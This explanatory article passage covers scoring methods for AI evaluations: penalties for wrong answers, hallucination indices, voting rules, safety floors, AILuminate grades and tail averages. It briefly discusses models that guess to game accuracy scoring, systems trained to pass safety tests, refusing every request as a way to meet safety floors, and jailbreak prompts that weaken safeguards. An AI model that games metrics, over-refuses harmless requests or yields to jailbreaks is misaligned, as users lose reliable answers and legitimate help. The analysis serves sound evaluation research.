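*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of scoring helps explain why language models keep stating plausible falsehoods. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. It shows that a system never maximises its expected score by declining to answer, whatever it believes about the correct answer. Suppose one model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and admits that it doesn't know the other 40. A second model knows the same 60 but guesses on the rest and gets 10 right. The second model scores 70 and the first scores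 60, even though the second gave 30 wrong answers.

The remedy is to subtract points for mistakes. Let k be the penalty for a wrong answer and p the probability that the system's answer is correct. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)k on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If the evaluator wants the system to answer only when p is above some threshold t, the two options must be equally good at p = t:

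t − (1 − t)k = 0, so k = t / (1 − t)

| Answer only if confidence is above | Penalty for a wrong answer | Guesser's score | Honest model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

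The penalty is the number of correct answers needed to make up for one wrong one. A penalty of 1 may be enough for a quiz game, but even 9 may be too low for drug doses, where a person can look up the answer if the system declines. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error is likely to do, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application and the users. They suggest choosing a threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and stating it in the instructions for each question.

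Telling models the threshold makes the comparison fairer. If it is hidden, models can't adjust to the penalty, so one that often abstains does well when the penalty is high and one that often guesses does well when it is low. If the threshold is stated, one model could be the best at every threshold by answering more questions when the penalty is low and fewer when it is high. Evaluators can check whether a model does this by comparing its accuracy and error rate at several thresholds.

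Kalai and colleagues also want penalties in the main benchmarks, not just in specialised tests of hallucination. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

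The mathematical proof shows that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, but whether this is why current models hallucinate also depends on how far developers train and select models for such scores. The survey of benchmarks makes the explanation plausible, though an experiment that trained similar models under different scoring rules would be stronger evidence. Like accuracy, the formula treats all wrong answers alike, a simplification the researchers acknowledge.

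Some systems hedge instead of declining to answer, for instance by saying that an answer is probably right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that hedging gives evaluators only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, but 75.3% of the models' wrong answers had no hedge. Hedging scored 0.56 on a measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

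The study also included questions that lacked information needed to answer them. When models attempted these questions, 52.0% of the answers were wrong, and the model first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information in only 27 of 471 cases. With a penalty of 3, those attempts would have averaged about −1.1 points each, so a model would have scored much higher by asking for clarification, provided the grader counted that as declining.

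### Hallucination in a public index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index includes a test that lets models decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test's first version, with 6,000 questions in 42 subjects and a score from −100 to 100. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a net score of 0 means as many correct as wrong answers, and declining carries no penalty. The net score is therefore the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This penalty of 1 point per wrong answer favours answering whenever a model is more than 50% confident.

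The penalty changes which model ranks first. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. The figures that Artificial Analysis publishes imply that Claude answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, and that Gemini answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. These shares can be used to calculate approximate scores under other penalties.

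| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

Gemini leads when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.54 points. The last two rows aren't forecasts, because either model might decline to answer more often if the instructions stated a higher penalty.

The Intelligence Index does not use the net score. In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis gives 10% of the weight to accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate, which is

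hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to answer correctly, so it does not show how often users receive wrong answers. A model with 90% correct answers, 8% wrong and 2% not attempted has a hallucination rate of 80%. Another with 20% correct, 8% wrong and 72% not attempted has a rate of 10%, although both answer 8 questions in 100 wrongly. Without the accuracy component, the index would reward a model that declines to answer almost every question.

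The two weights together imply a confidence threshold, which depends on the model. Let c be a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, so that its contribution to the index is 0.10c + 0.05(1 − h). When it attempts one more question instead of declining, a correct answer raises c, and slightly raises h too because it shrinks the denominator. A wrong answer only raises h. Weighing these effects by the probability of being correct, the attempt raises the expected index score if

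p > 1 / (3 − 2c − h)

as long as 2c + h is below 2. Above that, another attempt cannot help.

For a model with a hallucination rate of 40%, the threshold is 50% at 30% accuracy, about 63% at 50% accuracy, and 77% at 65% accuracy. The index therefore discourages guessing, especially in accurate models. This pattern comes from the choice of denominator. Artificial Analysis may not have intended it, and it would be hard to guess from the published weights of 10% and 5%.

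The 5% weight also determines how much a lower hallucination rate counts relative to gains elsewhere in the index. Cutting the rate by 15 percentage points adds 0.75 points to the index, as much as gaining 100 Elo points on the office projects of AA-Briefcase. A law firm might find that far too little. Artificial Analysis' *能力指数の方法論*, a Japanese page on its indices for particular kinds of work, describes one for finance. That index gives AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks, twice its weight in the main index, but keeps the weight for avoiding invented figures and citations at 5%.

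Weights also change as organisers revise an index. Raschka separates scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in his gallery and warns that a difference between them may come from the tests instead of the models.

### Voting instead of weighting

Evaluators who cannot agree on how much of one metric to trade for another can combine rankings instead of scores. They rank the systems on each metric or task, treat each ranking as a ballot, and use a voting rule to produce the overall order. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) adapted eight such rules from social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences.

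| Rule | How it compares systems |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first places |
| Borda | Gives a system one point for every system ranked below it, on each metric |
| Dowdall | Gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on |
| Threshold | Prefers the system with the fewest last places, and breaks ties by looking at the next-lowest places |
| Baldwin | Repeatedly removes the system with the lowest Borda score |
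| Condorcet | Picks the system that beats every other one on a majority of metrics, if there is one |
| Copeland | Subtracts the number of systems that beat it from the number it beats, by majority |
| Minimax | Prefers the system whose worst defeat by another system is smallest |

Changing the voting rule changed the results on well-known leaderboards. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, the winner under each of Plurality, Dowdall and Copeland was not the system with the highest mean. On the older GLUE, some rules moved the human baseline up by as many as 13 places. Humans were the best at several GLUE tasks, and Plurality and Dowdall reward first places. But Plurality is poor at ranking the rest, and it left 25 of the 30 GLUE systems tied with others.

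These comparisons show that the choice of rule matters, but they don't show which rule is right, because that depends on what the evaluator wants to reward. Voting still involves weights, since one vote per metric gives every metric equal influence, and several tasks of the same kind can outvote a single task of another kind. Rofin and colleagues therefore also offer a version that divides one vote among all the tasks in a group.

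Most of these rules rank A above B, even though A is less safe, because A is better on three of the four metrics. The Threshold rule does too when only A and B are compared, since A has one last place and B has three. If we add a third assistant that scores 0.50 on task success, speed and factuality and 0.60 on safety, A is still last on safety but B is no longer last on anything, so B wins. If the third assistant scored 0.50 on safety instead, neither A nor B would be last on anything, and A would win the tie-break. The order of A and B therefore depends on the safety score of an assistant that nobody would choose.

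Rofin and colleagues measured how often this happens by starting with two randomly chosen systems, adding the others one at a time and counting how often the order of the original two changed. On GLUE, the order changed an average of 2.8 times with Copeland and 8.0 times with Borda. It never changed with the mean, because a system's mean score does not depend on which other systems are in the comparison.

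### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that rules based on rankings cannot avoid such problems altogether. Applied to benchmarks with at least three systems and two metrics, his theorem says that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete ranking without contradictions for every possible combination of rankings by the metrics.
- If every metric ranks one system above another, so does the overall ranking.
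- The order of two systems depends only on how the metrics order those two.
- No single metric always decides the result.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) use Arrow's theorem to explain why benchmarks that combine rankings, which they call ordinal, are sensitive to the addition of irrelevant models. They call benchmarks that combine numerical scores cardinal. The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted mean on fixed scales, because the mean uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. But the mean avoids Arrow's problem only by relying on exchange rates between scores, and many evaluators turn to voting because they don't want to set those rates.

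Zhang and Hardt then tested seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. They measured diversity, meaning how much the ranking of models differs from task to task, and sensitivity to changes that should make no difference. *BenchBench* (2024), Social Foundations of Computation's software for these measurements, gives examples of such changes, including adding weak models and changing a metric in unimportant ways. The more diverse a benchmark was, the more its ranking shifted under such changes.

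That result is no reason to prefer benchmarks whose tasks all rank systems the same way. Their rankings would be stable, but most of their tasks would add no information. Safety and speed belong in the same evaluation because they are different qualities, and an unstable ranking suggests that the order of the systems depends on priorities. Publishing the separate metric scores shows this better than a single ranking.

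### When majority rankings are consistent

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics may never produce the ones that cause problems. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) investigated when a simple majority of metrics gives a consistent order. They used results from HELM, Stanford's evaluation project, for 23 older language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

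They first showed that the problem occurs in practice. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Each model lost to another on two of the three metrics, so there was no overall winner. A search through combinations of three metrics found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Gordienko and colleagues then examined three conditions, each of which rules out cycles. The first two do so when the number of metrics is odd.

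- Single-peaked rankings. One can line up the models so that every metric has a favourite and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, if models are in order of size, speed may favour the smallest and accuracy one of the larger ones.
- Group-separable rankings. Any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one whole group above the other, though metrics may disagree about which group is better.
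- Nearly identical rankings. Any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

At least one of the conditions held on all 57 subjects in 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested. Because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, majority rankings were consistent more often, in 93.65% of individual cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

The consistency of majority rankings depended on the choice of metrics. With three metrics, the rankings were consistent in every case when all three measured accuracy, but in only 80.84% of cases when one measured accuracy and the other two measured speed and length. The accuracy metrics differed mainly in how strictly they matched the wording of an answer, so voting was most reliable when there was little disagreement to resolve. None of the metrics measured safety, so the percentages may not apply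 to evaluations that include it. Most of the tests also involved only three to five models, and the conditions held less often for larger sets.

On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only 4 of 80 datasets met one of the conditions, though 40 had a consistent majority ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other despite a cycle in the full ranking. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside the group, then choosing from it according to the application's priorities. This gave a shortlist for 18 of the 19.

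A consistent majority ranking can still neglect the most important metric, because it disregards the size of gaps just as a win rate does.

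## Minimum scores that good results elsewhere cannot offset

Weights and most voting rules let a system make up for poor safety with good results elsewhere. A floor, or minimum score, prevents this because the evaluator excludes every system that misses it before ranking the rest by aggregate score. With a safety floor of 0.80, assistant A (0.55) is excluded and only B (0.90) remains.

Even a large weight does not guarantee this. Under the swing weights in the previous section, an assistant with perfect scores for task success, speed and factuality but only 0.65 for safety would get 0.854 overall, just above B's 0.850. The floor would exclude that assistant as well.

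A floor treats all passing safety scores the same, whether they are 0.81 or 0.99. An evaluator who wants developers to keep improving safety should therefore also include safety in the aggregate score that ranks the systems that pass.

### Floors, caps and vetoes

An evaluator can set a minimum average score, a maximum rate for a defined failure, or a rule that excludes a system after a single severe event. Assistants C and D show how much the choice matters.

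| Requirement | Assistant C | Assistant D |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: mean quality of at least 0.90 | Passes (0.931) | Passes (0.920) |
| Cap: severe failures in at most 5% of conversations | Passes (2%) | Passes (0%) |
| Cap: severe failures in at most 1% of conversations | Fails (2%) | Passes (0%) |
| Veto: no severe failure in 1,000 conversations | Fails (20 failures) | Passes (none) |

C passes the floor despite its 20 severe failures. Raising the floor would not help, because a floor of 0.925 would exclude D and keep C. The safety floor that B passed has the same weakness, since a safety score of 0.90 could mean a severe failure in one run out of ten.

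A cap on severe failures applies however good the other conversations were, but the evaluator has to define a severe failure and decide how many to allow. A veto is simpler to state, but it gets stricter as the test gets longer. A system that fails severely once in 1,000 conversations on average has a 90% chance of getting through 100 conversations without a severe failure, a 37% chance of getting through 1,000, and almost no chance of getting through 10,000. Because a short test favors the developer, the evaluator should fix the number of conversations in advance. A person should also check each failure that triggers a veto, since a single grading mistake can exclude a good system.

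### Acceptance before ranking

Lonkar turns the principle that a composite score may rank only acceptable systems into a formal rule for programs that read financial documents. A program qualifies for automatic processing only if

aggregate score ≥ τ, and Uₘ ≤ ηₘ for every critical error type m

where τ is the minimum aggregate score, ηₘ is the highest tolerable rate of error m, and Uₘ is the upper confidence limit of the measured rate. The critical errors include wrong amounts, wrong account identifiers, wrong currencies and lost minus signs. Every condition must hold, so a very low rate of wrong amounts cannot make up for a high rate of lost minus signs.

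In Lonkar's invented example, the program with the higher aggregate score does not qualify because the upper limit for its sign-error rate exceeds the maximum allowed. A program with a lower aggregate score and no excessive error rate does qualify. The rejected program may still be useful if a person checks its output. Lonkar describes four possible verdicts: research only, use with human checks, automation of low-risk fields, and full automation within a defined scope.

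Lonkar wants the people responsible for the work to set the limits before they see any test results, and not to relax them if no program qualifies. The case for the rule is theoretical, with no data on whether it leads to fewer serious errors than a weighted score would.

### A separate safety score can hide a tail too

Rabanser and colleagues compute an agent's overall reliability as the mean of its consistency, predictability and robustness scores. They leave safety out so that the mean cannot obscure rare catastrophes, such as those of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a separate, hard constraint. The safety score itself is

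safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

where P(violation) is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a stated rule, and E(severity | violation) is the mean severity of those tasks. The rules for a customer service agent include verifying the customer's identity and charging the correct amount. A language model looks for violations and rates each one as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0). If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the most severe violation counts.

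The formula gives the researchers' own example a score of 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99, which looks excellent. Agents with much milder problems get the same score.

| Violations | P(violation) | Mean severity | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High severity in 1% of tasks | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Medium severity in 2% of tasks | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Low severity in 4% of tasks | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

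Scoring safety separately prevents good consistency from offsetting a catastrophe. But the safety score is an average over tasks, so 99 harmless tasks can still offset a catastrophic one. An agent that caused catastrophic harm in 5% of its tasks could still meet a minimum safety score of 0.95.

Rabanser and colleagues also report the two parts of the formula separately, which would distinguish the three agents in the table. However, mean severity can improve as an agent gets worse. An agent whose only violation is high-severity has a mean severity of 1.0. If it also commits nine low-severity violations in other tasks, the mean drops to 0.325. Counting the violations at each severity level avoids this problem, and the researchers publish such a breakdown for τ-bench, their customer service test.

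### Severity classes and tolerated rates

Safety engineers sort failures into severity classes and set a maximum rate for each class, so fewer minor failures cannot make up for more catastrophic ones. According to Rabanser and colleagues, aviation has tiers of risk with explicit probabilities, and the most severe tier has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

For industrial safety systems, they cite the limit for safety integrity level 4, the strictest level, as a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000. They do not say whether this is per hour or per use, so it cannot be compared with the aviation target, and anyone who wants to adopt it would need to check the standard.

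The same approach would work for the invented assistants. Suppose a company tolerates clumsy replies in 5% of conversations but the loss of a customer's records in only 1 in 10,000. C loses records at 200 times the tolerated rate, so it would fail however good its replies were in other conversations.

Lonkar proposes five classes of error, from cosmetic errors to those with critical safety, compliance or legal consequences. The right class for an error depends on how people use the output. A wrong date is in the middle class if it only affects a search index, but in the most serious class if it determines a filing deadline.

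AI developers have no common set of severity classes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that the field has no agreed definition of failure and call for standard failure types with severity classes. They also want benchmarks to report severity and the worst results instead of means. Tolerated incident rates are also hard to apply, because developers rarely record how much people use a system. Without a denominator such as miles driven, hours of work or number of tool calls, nobody can turn a list of incidents into a rate and compare it with a limit.

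### How AILuminate grades hazards

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chat systems. Its current safety test, v1.0, covers twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. The official test has 12,000 private prompts per language, and a group of evaluator models labels each response as violating the rules or not.

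According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, every grade except the top one depends on how a system's share of violating responses compares with that of a reference system. MLCommons derives the reference system from the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses |
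| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Each system gets a grade for every hazard and an overall grade. The overall grade depends on the percentage of all responses that are violations, so good results on some hazards can offset a bad result on another. Suppose each of the twelve hazards has 1,000 prompts, and 1% of the reference system's responses on each hazard are violations. A system with 40 violations on weapons and one on each of the other eleven hazards would be graded Poor on weapons, because its violation rate there is four times the reference rate. But it would have 51 violations in total, compared with the reference system's 120. That is a ratio of 0.43, so its overall grade would be Very Good.

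The detailed report includes the Poor grade, but the vendor's advertising might not, because MLCommons's messaging rules let a vendor leave out every grade except the overall one. The vendor must still identify the system, the language and the benchmark version.

An earlier trial version, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), did not allow this kind of offsetting. A system's overall grade was the lowest of its seven hazard grades, a rule meant to reduce the risk of overstating its safety. Five of the 13 models tested got the worst possible overall grade, even though two of them had better grades on some hazards.

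Only the Excellent grade is an absolute standard, and none of the 15 systems in the English v1.0 results, all from 2024, achieved it. The other grades depend on how safe the reference system is. MLCommons warns that a system graded Good can still pose risks, because the grade means only that its risk is no higher than the reference system's. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) still uses the same five grades, applying them to systems under attack from prompts designed to defeat their safeguards.

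### Objections to floors

Nobody can prove that a minimum score should be 0.80 rather than 0.79. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* reports that its working group considered dozens of grading proposals. The group found fixed cut-offs easy to understand, but had little evidence for where to put them and thought that some hazards, such as child abuse material, would need stricter ones. Comparing systems with a reference system lets the limits vary by hazard, but it doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because someone still has to choose the reference system and the multiples that separate the grades.

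A limit is easier to defend if it follows from the consequences of failure. If a company handles 10,000 conversations a month and can restore at most five customers' records in that time, it needs to cap the failure rate at 0.05%. Evaluators can also check how much the exact number matters. Any safety floor above 0.55 and no higher than 0.90 excludes A and keeps B, so choosing 0.75 or 0.85 leads to the same decision.

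Floors also make verdicts change abruptly. With a floor of 0.80, a system that scores 0.799 is rejected while one that scores 0.801 is accepted, although users would not notice the difference. Some abrupt change is unavoidable when the decision is whether to deploy a system, but intermediate verdicts like Lonkar's make it smaller. A system just below the limit for full automation could still be used under human supervision. Publishing the score along with the verdict lets readers see how close the system was to the limit.

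Random variation is a more serious problem near the floor. A system whose true safety score is exactly 0.80 has about an even chance of passing a floor of 0.80. Testing it three times and reporting the best result raises that chance to nearly 88%. Grades are also unstable when they depend on a small number of failures. In the weapons category of the MLCommons trial version, the reference model gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of 2,290 prompts, or about seven. A model with about seven more unsafe responses than that could have received a worse grade.

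The usual remedy is to apply the floor to the lower confidence limit instead of the score, or a cap to the upper limit of the failure rate, as Lonkar does. Suppose B's safety score of 0.90 is the share of test items it passed. With 100 items, the formula from the first section gives a lower limit of 0.84, so B clears the floor of 0.80. With 30 items, the limit is 0.79 and B fails. A system that scored 0.82 would need more than 1,400 items to clear the floor.

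Unlike a veto, which gives developers a reason to test less, this rule encourages more testing. However, it excludes some adequate systems for lack of evidence, and it excludes more of them as the number of floors grows. An adequate system with a 95% chance of clearing each of seven independent floors has only a 70% chance of clearing all seven.

Confidence limits of this kind do not cover grading errors. For the MLCommons trial version, people checked 660 responses that the automatic grader had marked unsafe and 660 that it had not. They judged 358 of the first group and 88 of the second to be unsafe. The sample was chosen to cover many models and hazards, so these figures are not error rates for the whole test. Still, a cap of 0.1% on unsafe responses means little if the grader wrongly passes a much larger share of responses. Version 1.0 uses several evaluator models, and MLCommons still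 lists their errors among the sources of substantial uncertainty.

Developers may also train a system to pass the test without making it safer in general, which Rabanser and colleagues warn could create a false sense of security. Private prompts, such as those in the official AILuminate test, make training to the test harder, but a pass still applies only to the conditions tested. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned Good or Very Good grades on AILuminate under ordinary use, but every model tested became less safe when prompts tried to break its safeguards. MLCommons says in its French results that a good result shows only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

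The easiest way for an assistant to meet a minimum safety score is to refuse every request, because it then never gives dangerous instructions. The MLCommons trial version did not test whether models refused harmless requests. Strict safety requirements can also make models worse in other ways. According to Stanford HAI, recent studies found that training to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

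An evaluator can limit these drawbacks by also setting floors for the other qualities and a cap on refusals of harmless requests. Lonkar's minimum aggregate score serves a similar purpose. But with several floors, no system may be left to rank. If the company with the safety floor of 0.80 also required a task success of 0.85, A would fail on safety and B would fail on task success, where it scored 0.80. The company would then have to keep people in charge of the work, wait for a better assistant, or lower one of its floors and explain why.

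## Percentiles, averages of the worst results, and full distributions

A limit on severe failures can rule out assistant C when a minimum mean score does not, but the evaluator first has to define a severe failure. Low percentiles and averages of the worst results describe a system's lowest scores without requiring that definition.

### Low percentiles and tail averages

Sort the n scores from lowest to highest, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, where a higher score is better. Choose a share p, such as 5%, and let k be p × n, rounded up to a whole number. Then

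percentile at p = xₖ

tail average at p = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) / k

The percentile is the highest score among the worst k results, and the tail average is the mean of those k results. For 1,000 conversations and a share of 5%, k is 50. C's 50 lowest scores are 20 zeros and 30 scores of 0.95, so its 5th percentile is 0.95 and its tail average is 30 × 0.95 / 50 = 0.57. D scored 0.92 in every conversation, so its percentile and tail average are both 0.92 at any share.

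| Share p | C's percentile | C's tail average | D, both figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.912 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.931 | 0.92 |

The 5th percentile favours C because C fails less than 5% of the time. C could lose the records of 49 customers in 1,000 and its 5th percentile would still be 0.95. The 1st percentile reveals the failures, but a percentile doesn't depend on how bad the results below it are. Suppose C's 20 failures scored 0.5 instead of 0. Its 1st percentile, the tenth-lowest score, would be 0.5. If nine of those failures then dropped to 0, the 1st percentile would stay at 0.5, while the average of the worst 1% would fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

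A tail average depends on both the number of failures and their severity, but it doesn't separate the two. C's 0.57 could also come from 50 mediocre conversations that each scored 0.57. The tail average also can't fall further once complete failures fill the tail. At a share of 1%, C scores 0, and so would an assistant that failed in half its conversations. Reporting the failure rate alongside the tail average distinguishes these cases.

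*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) uses a percentile as a pass mark. It gives each experiment a ratio that is at least 1 if the agent passes. A trial is green if the 5th percentile of the ratios is at least 1, yellow if only their mean is, and red if the mean is below 1. The yellow grade usefully identifies agents that pass on average but not consistently. But under this rule, if a conversation needed a score of 0.90 to pass, C would be green, because 98% of its conversations pass. The rule suits work where a person can find and redo the failed 5%, but it is too lenient where a single failure does lasting damage.

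Several percentiles together show more of the distribution than one does. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) lists the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles next to the mean for three agents on 62 tasks. It compares the agents percentile by percentile, not task by task, so one agent's 10th percentile may come from a different task than another's. A higher 10th percentile therefore doesn't mean that an agent did better on the tasks where another agent scored lowest.

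Neither summary adds much when runs simply pass or fail. If a system fails a share f of its runs, its tail average at p is 1 − f/p, or 0 if f is larger than p, so it can be calculated from the failure rate. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) avoids this problem in a game where agents can kill creatures. The game's built-in flags record only whether an agent killed each type of creature at least once, which would make the most destructive agents look better than they are, so the evaluation counts every death and averages the worst 10% of episodes.

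### Losses, labels and tied scores

Tail averages come from finance, where they are called conditional value at risk (CVaR), tail value at risk or expected shortfall. Financial papers usually measure losses, so the worst results are in the upper tail. Some AI papers measure harm the same way, with higher numbers being worse.

Papers also label CVaR differently. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), CVaR at 0.2 is the average of the worst 20% of runs. In *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), which measures harm, CVaR at 0.95 is the average of the worst 5% of prompts. Writing "average of the worst 5%" avoids confusion.

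Tied scores can cause a calculation error. The formula in *SHARP* averages every result at least as bad as the percentile. C's 5th percentile is 0.95, and all 1,000 of its scores are 0.95 or lower, so the formula would give C's ordinary mean of 0.931 as the tail average. Averaging exactly the worst 50 results gives the correct 0.57. Ties matter less on a finely graded scale, but many AI evaluations use only a few possible scores.

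### Score-distribution curves

A curve can show all the percentiles at once. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended such curves for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. For every possible score τ, the curve gives the share of runs that scored higher:

height of the curve at τ = number of runs with a score above τ / total number of runs

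This version assumes the same number of runs for every task. C's curve stays at 98% from a score of 0 up to 0.95, and D's stays at 100% up to 0.92, after which each drops to zero. The gap of two percentage points at the left of the chart represents C's failures and is easy to overlook, so a chart meant to show rare failures should enlarge that region.

The same curve also gives the median, which is the score at which it crosses 50%, and the 5th percentile, which is the score at which it falls below 95%. If no score is negative, the area under the curve is the mean, which for C is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931.

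Agarwal and colleagues build the curve from individual runs instead of averaging each task's runs first. Averaging first would hide occasional complete failures on a task where a program usually does well. Their curves for programs trained on 55 Atari games also showed differences that a single number would hide. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and an average human scores 1, a program called IQN scored above 2 more often than another called Rainbow, but exceeded lower thresholds less often.

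### The interquartile mean and the optimality gap

Agarwal and colleagues also wanted a single number that a few extreme results could not dominate. Two of the programs, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored more than 50 times the human reference on the game James Bond, which inflated their mean scores. The median avoids this problem, but it doesn't change even if a program scores zero on nearly half the games. It also varies a lot from one small set of runs to another. Published comparisons on a smaller Atari benchmark mostly used three or five runs per game.

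To calculate the interquartile mean, the evaluator discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. The interquartile mean varies less than the median, so researchers need fewer runs to detect an improvement.

Discarding the lowest quarter is a serious drawback when evaluating safety. C's interquartile mean is 0.95 and D's is 0.92, an even larger lead for C than on the ordinary mean. C could lose customers' records in 250 of 1,000 conversations and its interquartile mean would still be 0.95. Statisticians call such a summary robust to outliers, which keeps a few lucky games from distorting the result but can also hide catastrophes. Agarwal and colleagues were comparing learning methods on video games, where a terrible score harms nobody. The interquartile mean is a reasonable choice for that, but not for deciding whether an assistant is safe to deploy.

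They recommended a second summary that does use the low scores. The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target γ:

optimality gap = mean of max(γ − x, 0)

A lower optimality gap is better. Scores above the target γ count the same as scores at the target, so excellent results cannot offset poor ones. In the Atari comparison, γ was 1, the human reference. The ranking by optimality gap differed from the rankings by median and interquartile mean. Newer programs had typically improved relative to humans on average, but seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level.

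Whether C or D has the smaller gap depends on the target, γ. With γ = 1, C's gap is 0.069 and D's is 0.080. These gaps equal 1 minus each mean because no conversation scored above 1. With γ = 0.90, C's gap is 0.018 and D's is 0. D has the smaller gap for any target below about 0.94. An evaluator should therefore set γ at the lowest acceptable score rather than at a perfect score. Even then, the gap is an average, so one conversation that falls short by 0.90 counts the same as 90 that each fall short by 0.01.

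The study also found that, on a set of simulated robot-control tasks, most methods did not consistently outperform the earlier methods they were reported to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 tasks, several published improvements had only a 50–70% chance of holding on a randomly chosen task. These findings concern chance variation between runs more than rare failures, and they date from a time when reinforcement learning on games was a much larger part of AI research, but the advice to publish the full distribution applies just as well to language models.

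### Stochastic dominance

One system has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its score is at least as high at every percentile. Everyone who prefers higher scores should then choose it, however they feel about risk, so the choice of summary doesn't matter.

Neither C nor D has first-order dominance over the other, because C's percentile is lower than D's up to a share of 2% and higher above that. Agarwal and colleagues found that such dominance is rare on benchmarks with many tasks, because the curves usually cross.

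Second-order dominance is easier to achieve than first-order dominance. A system achieves it over another if its tail average is at least as high for every share of worst results. Every risk-averse person, meaning anyone who values an extra point less the higher the score already is, should then prefer that system.

D has the higher tail average at every share below about 63%, and C has the higher one above that, so neither system has second-order dominance over the other. The tail average at a share of 100% is the mean, so a system can never dominate one with a higher mean. Two risk-averse people can therefore disagree about which of C and D is better. Someone who values each score at its square root would prefer D, by 0.959 to 0.955. Someone only slightly averse to risk, who raises each score to the power 0.9, would prefer C, by 0.936 to 0.928.

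The result depends on the score for a lost set of records. If that score were −1 instead of 0, C's tail average would be below 0.92 at every share. D would then have second-order dominance over C, and only people willing to gamble would have reason to choose C.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean is a more familiar way to penalise risk, but it also penalises unexpectedly good results. Suppose one system always scores 0.50, and another scores 0.50 on 90% of items and 1.00 on the rest. The second system never does worse than the first, but its mean is 0.55 and its standard deviation is 0.15, so it gets 0.40 while the first gets 0.50. A tail average cannot rank a system below another that it never does worse than.

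### Ranking language models by dominance

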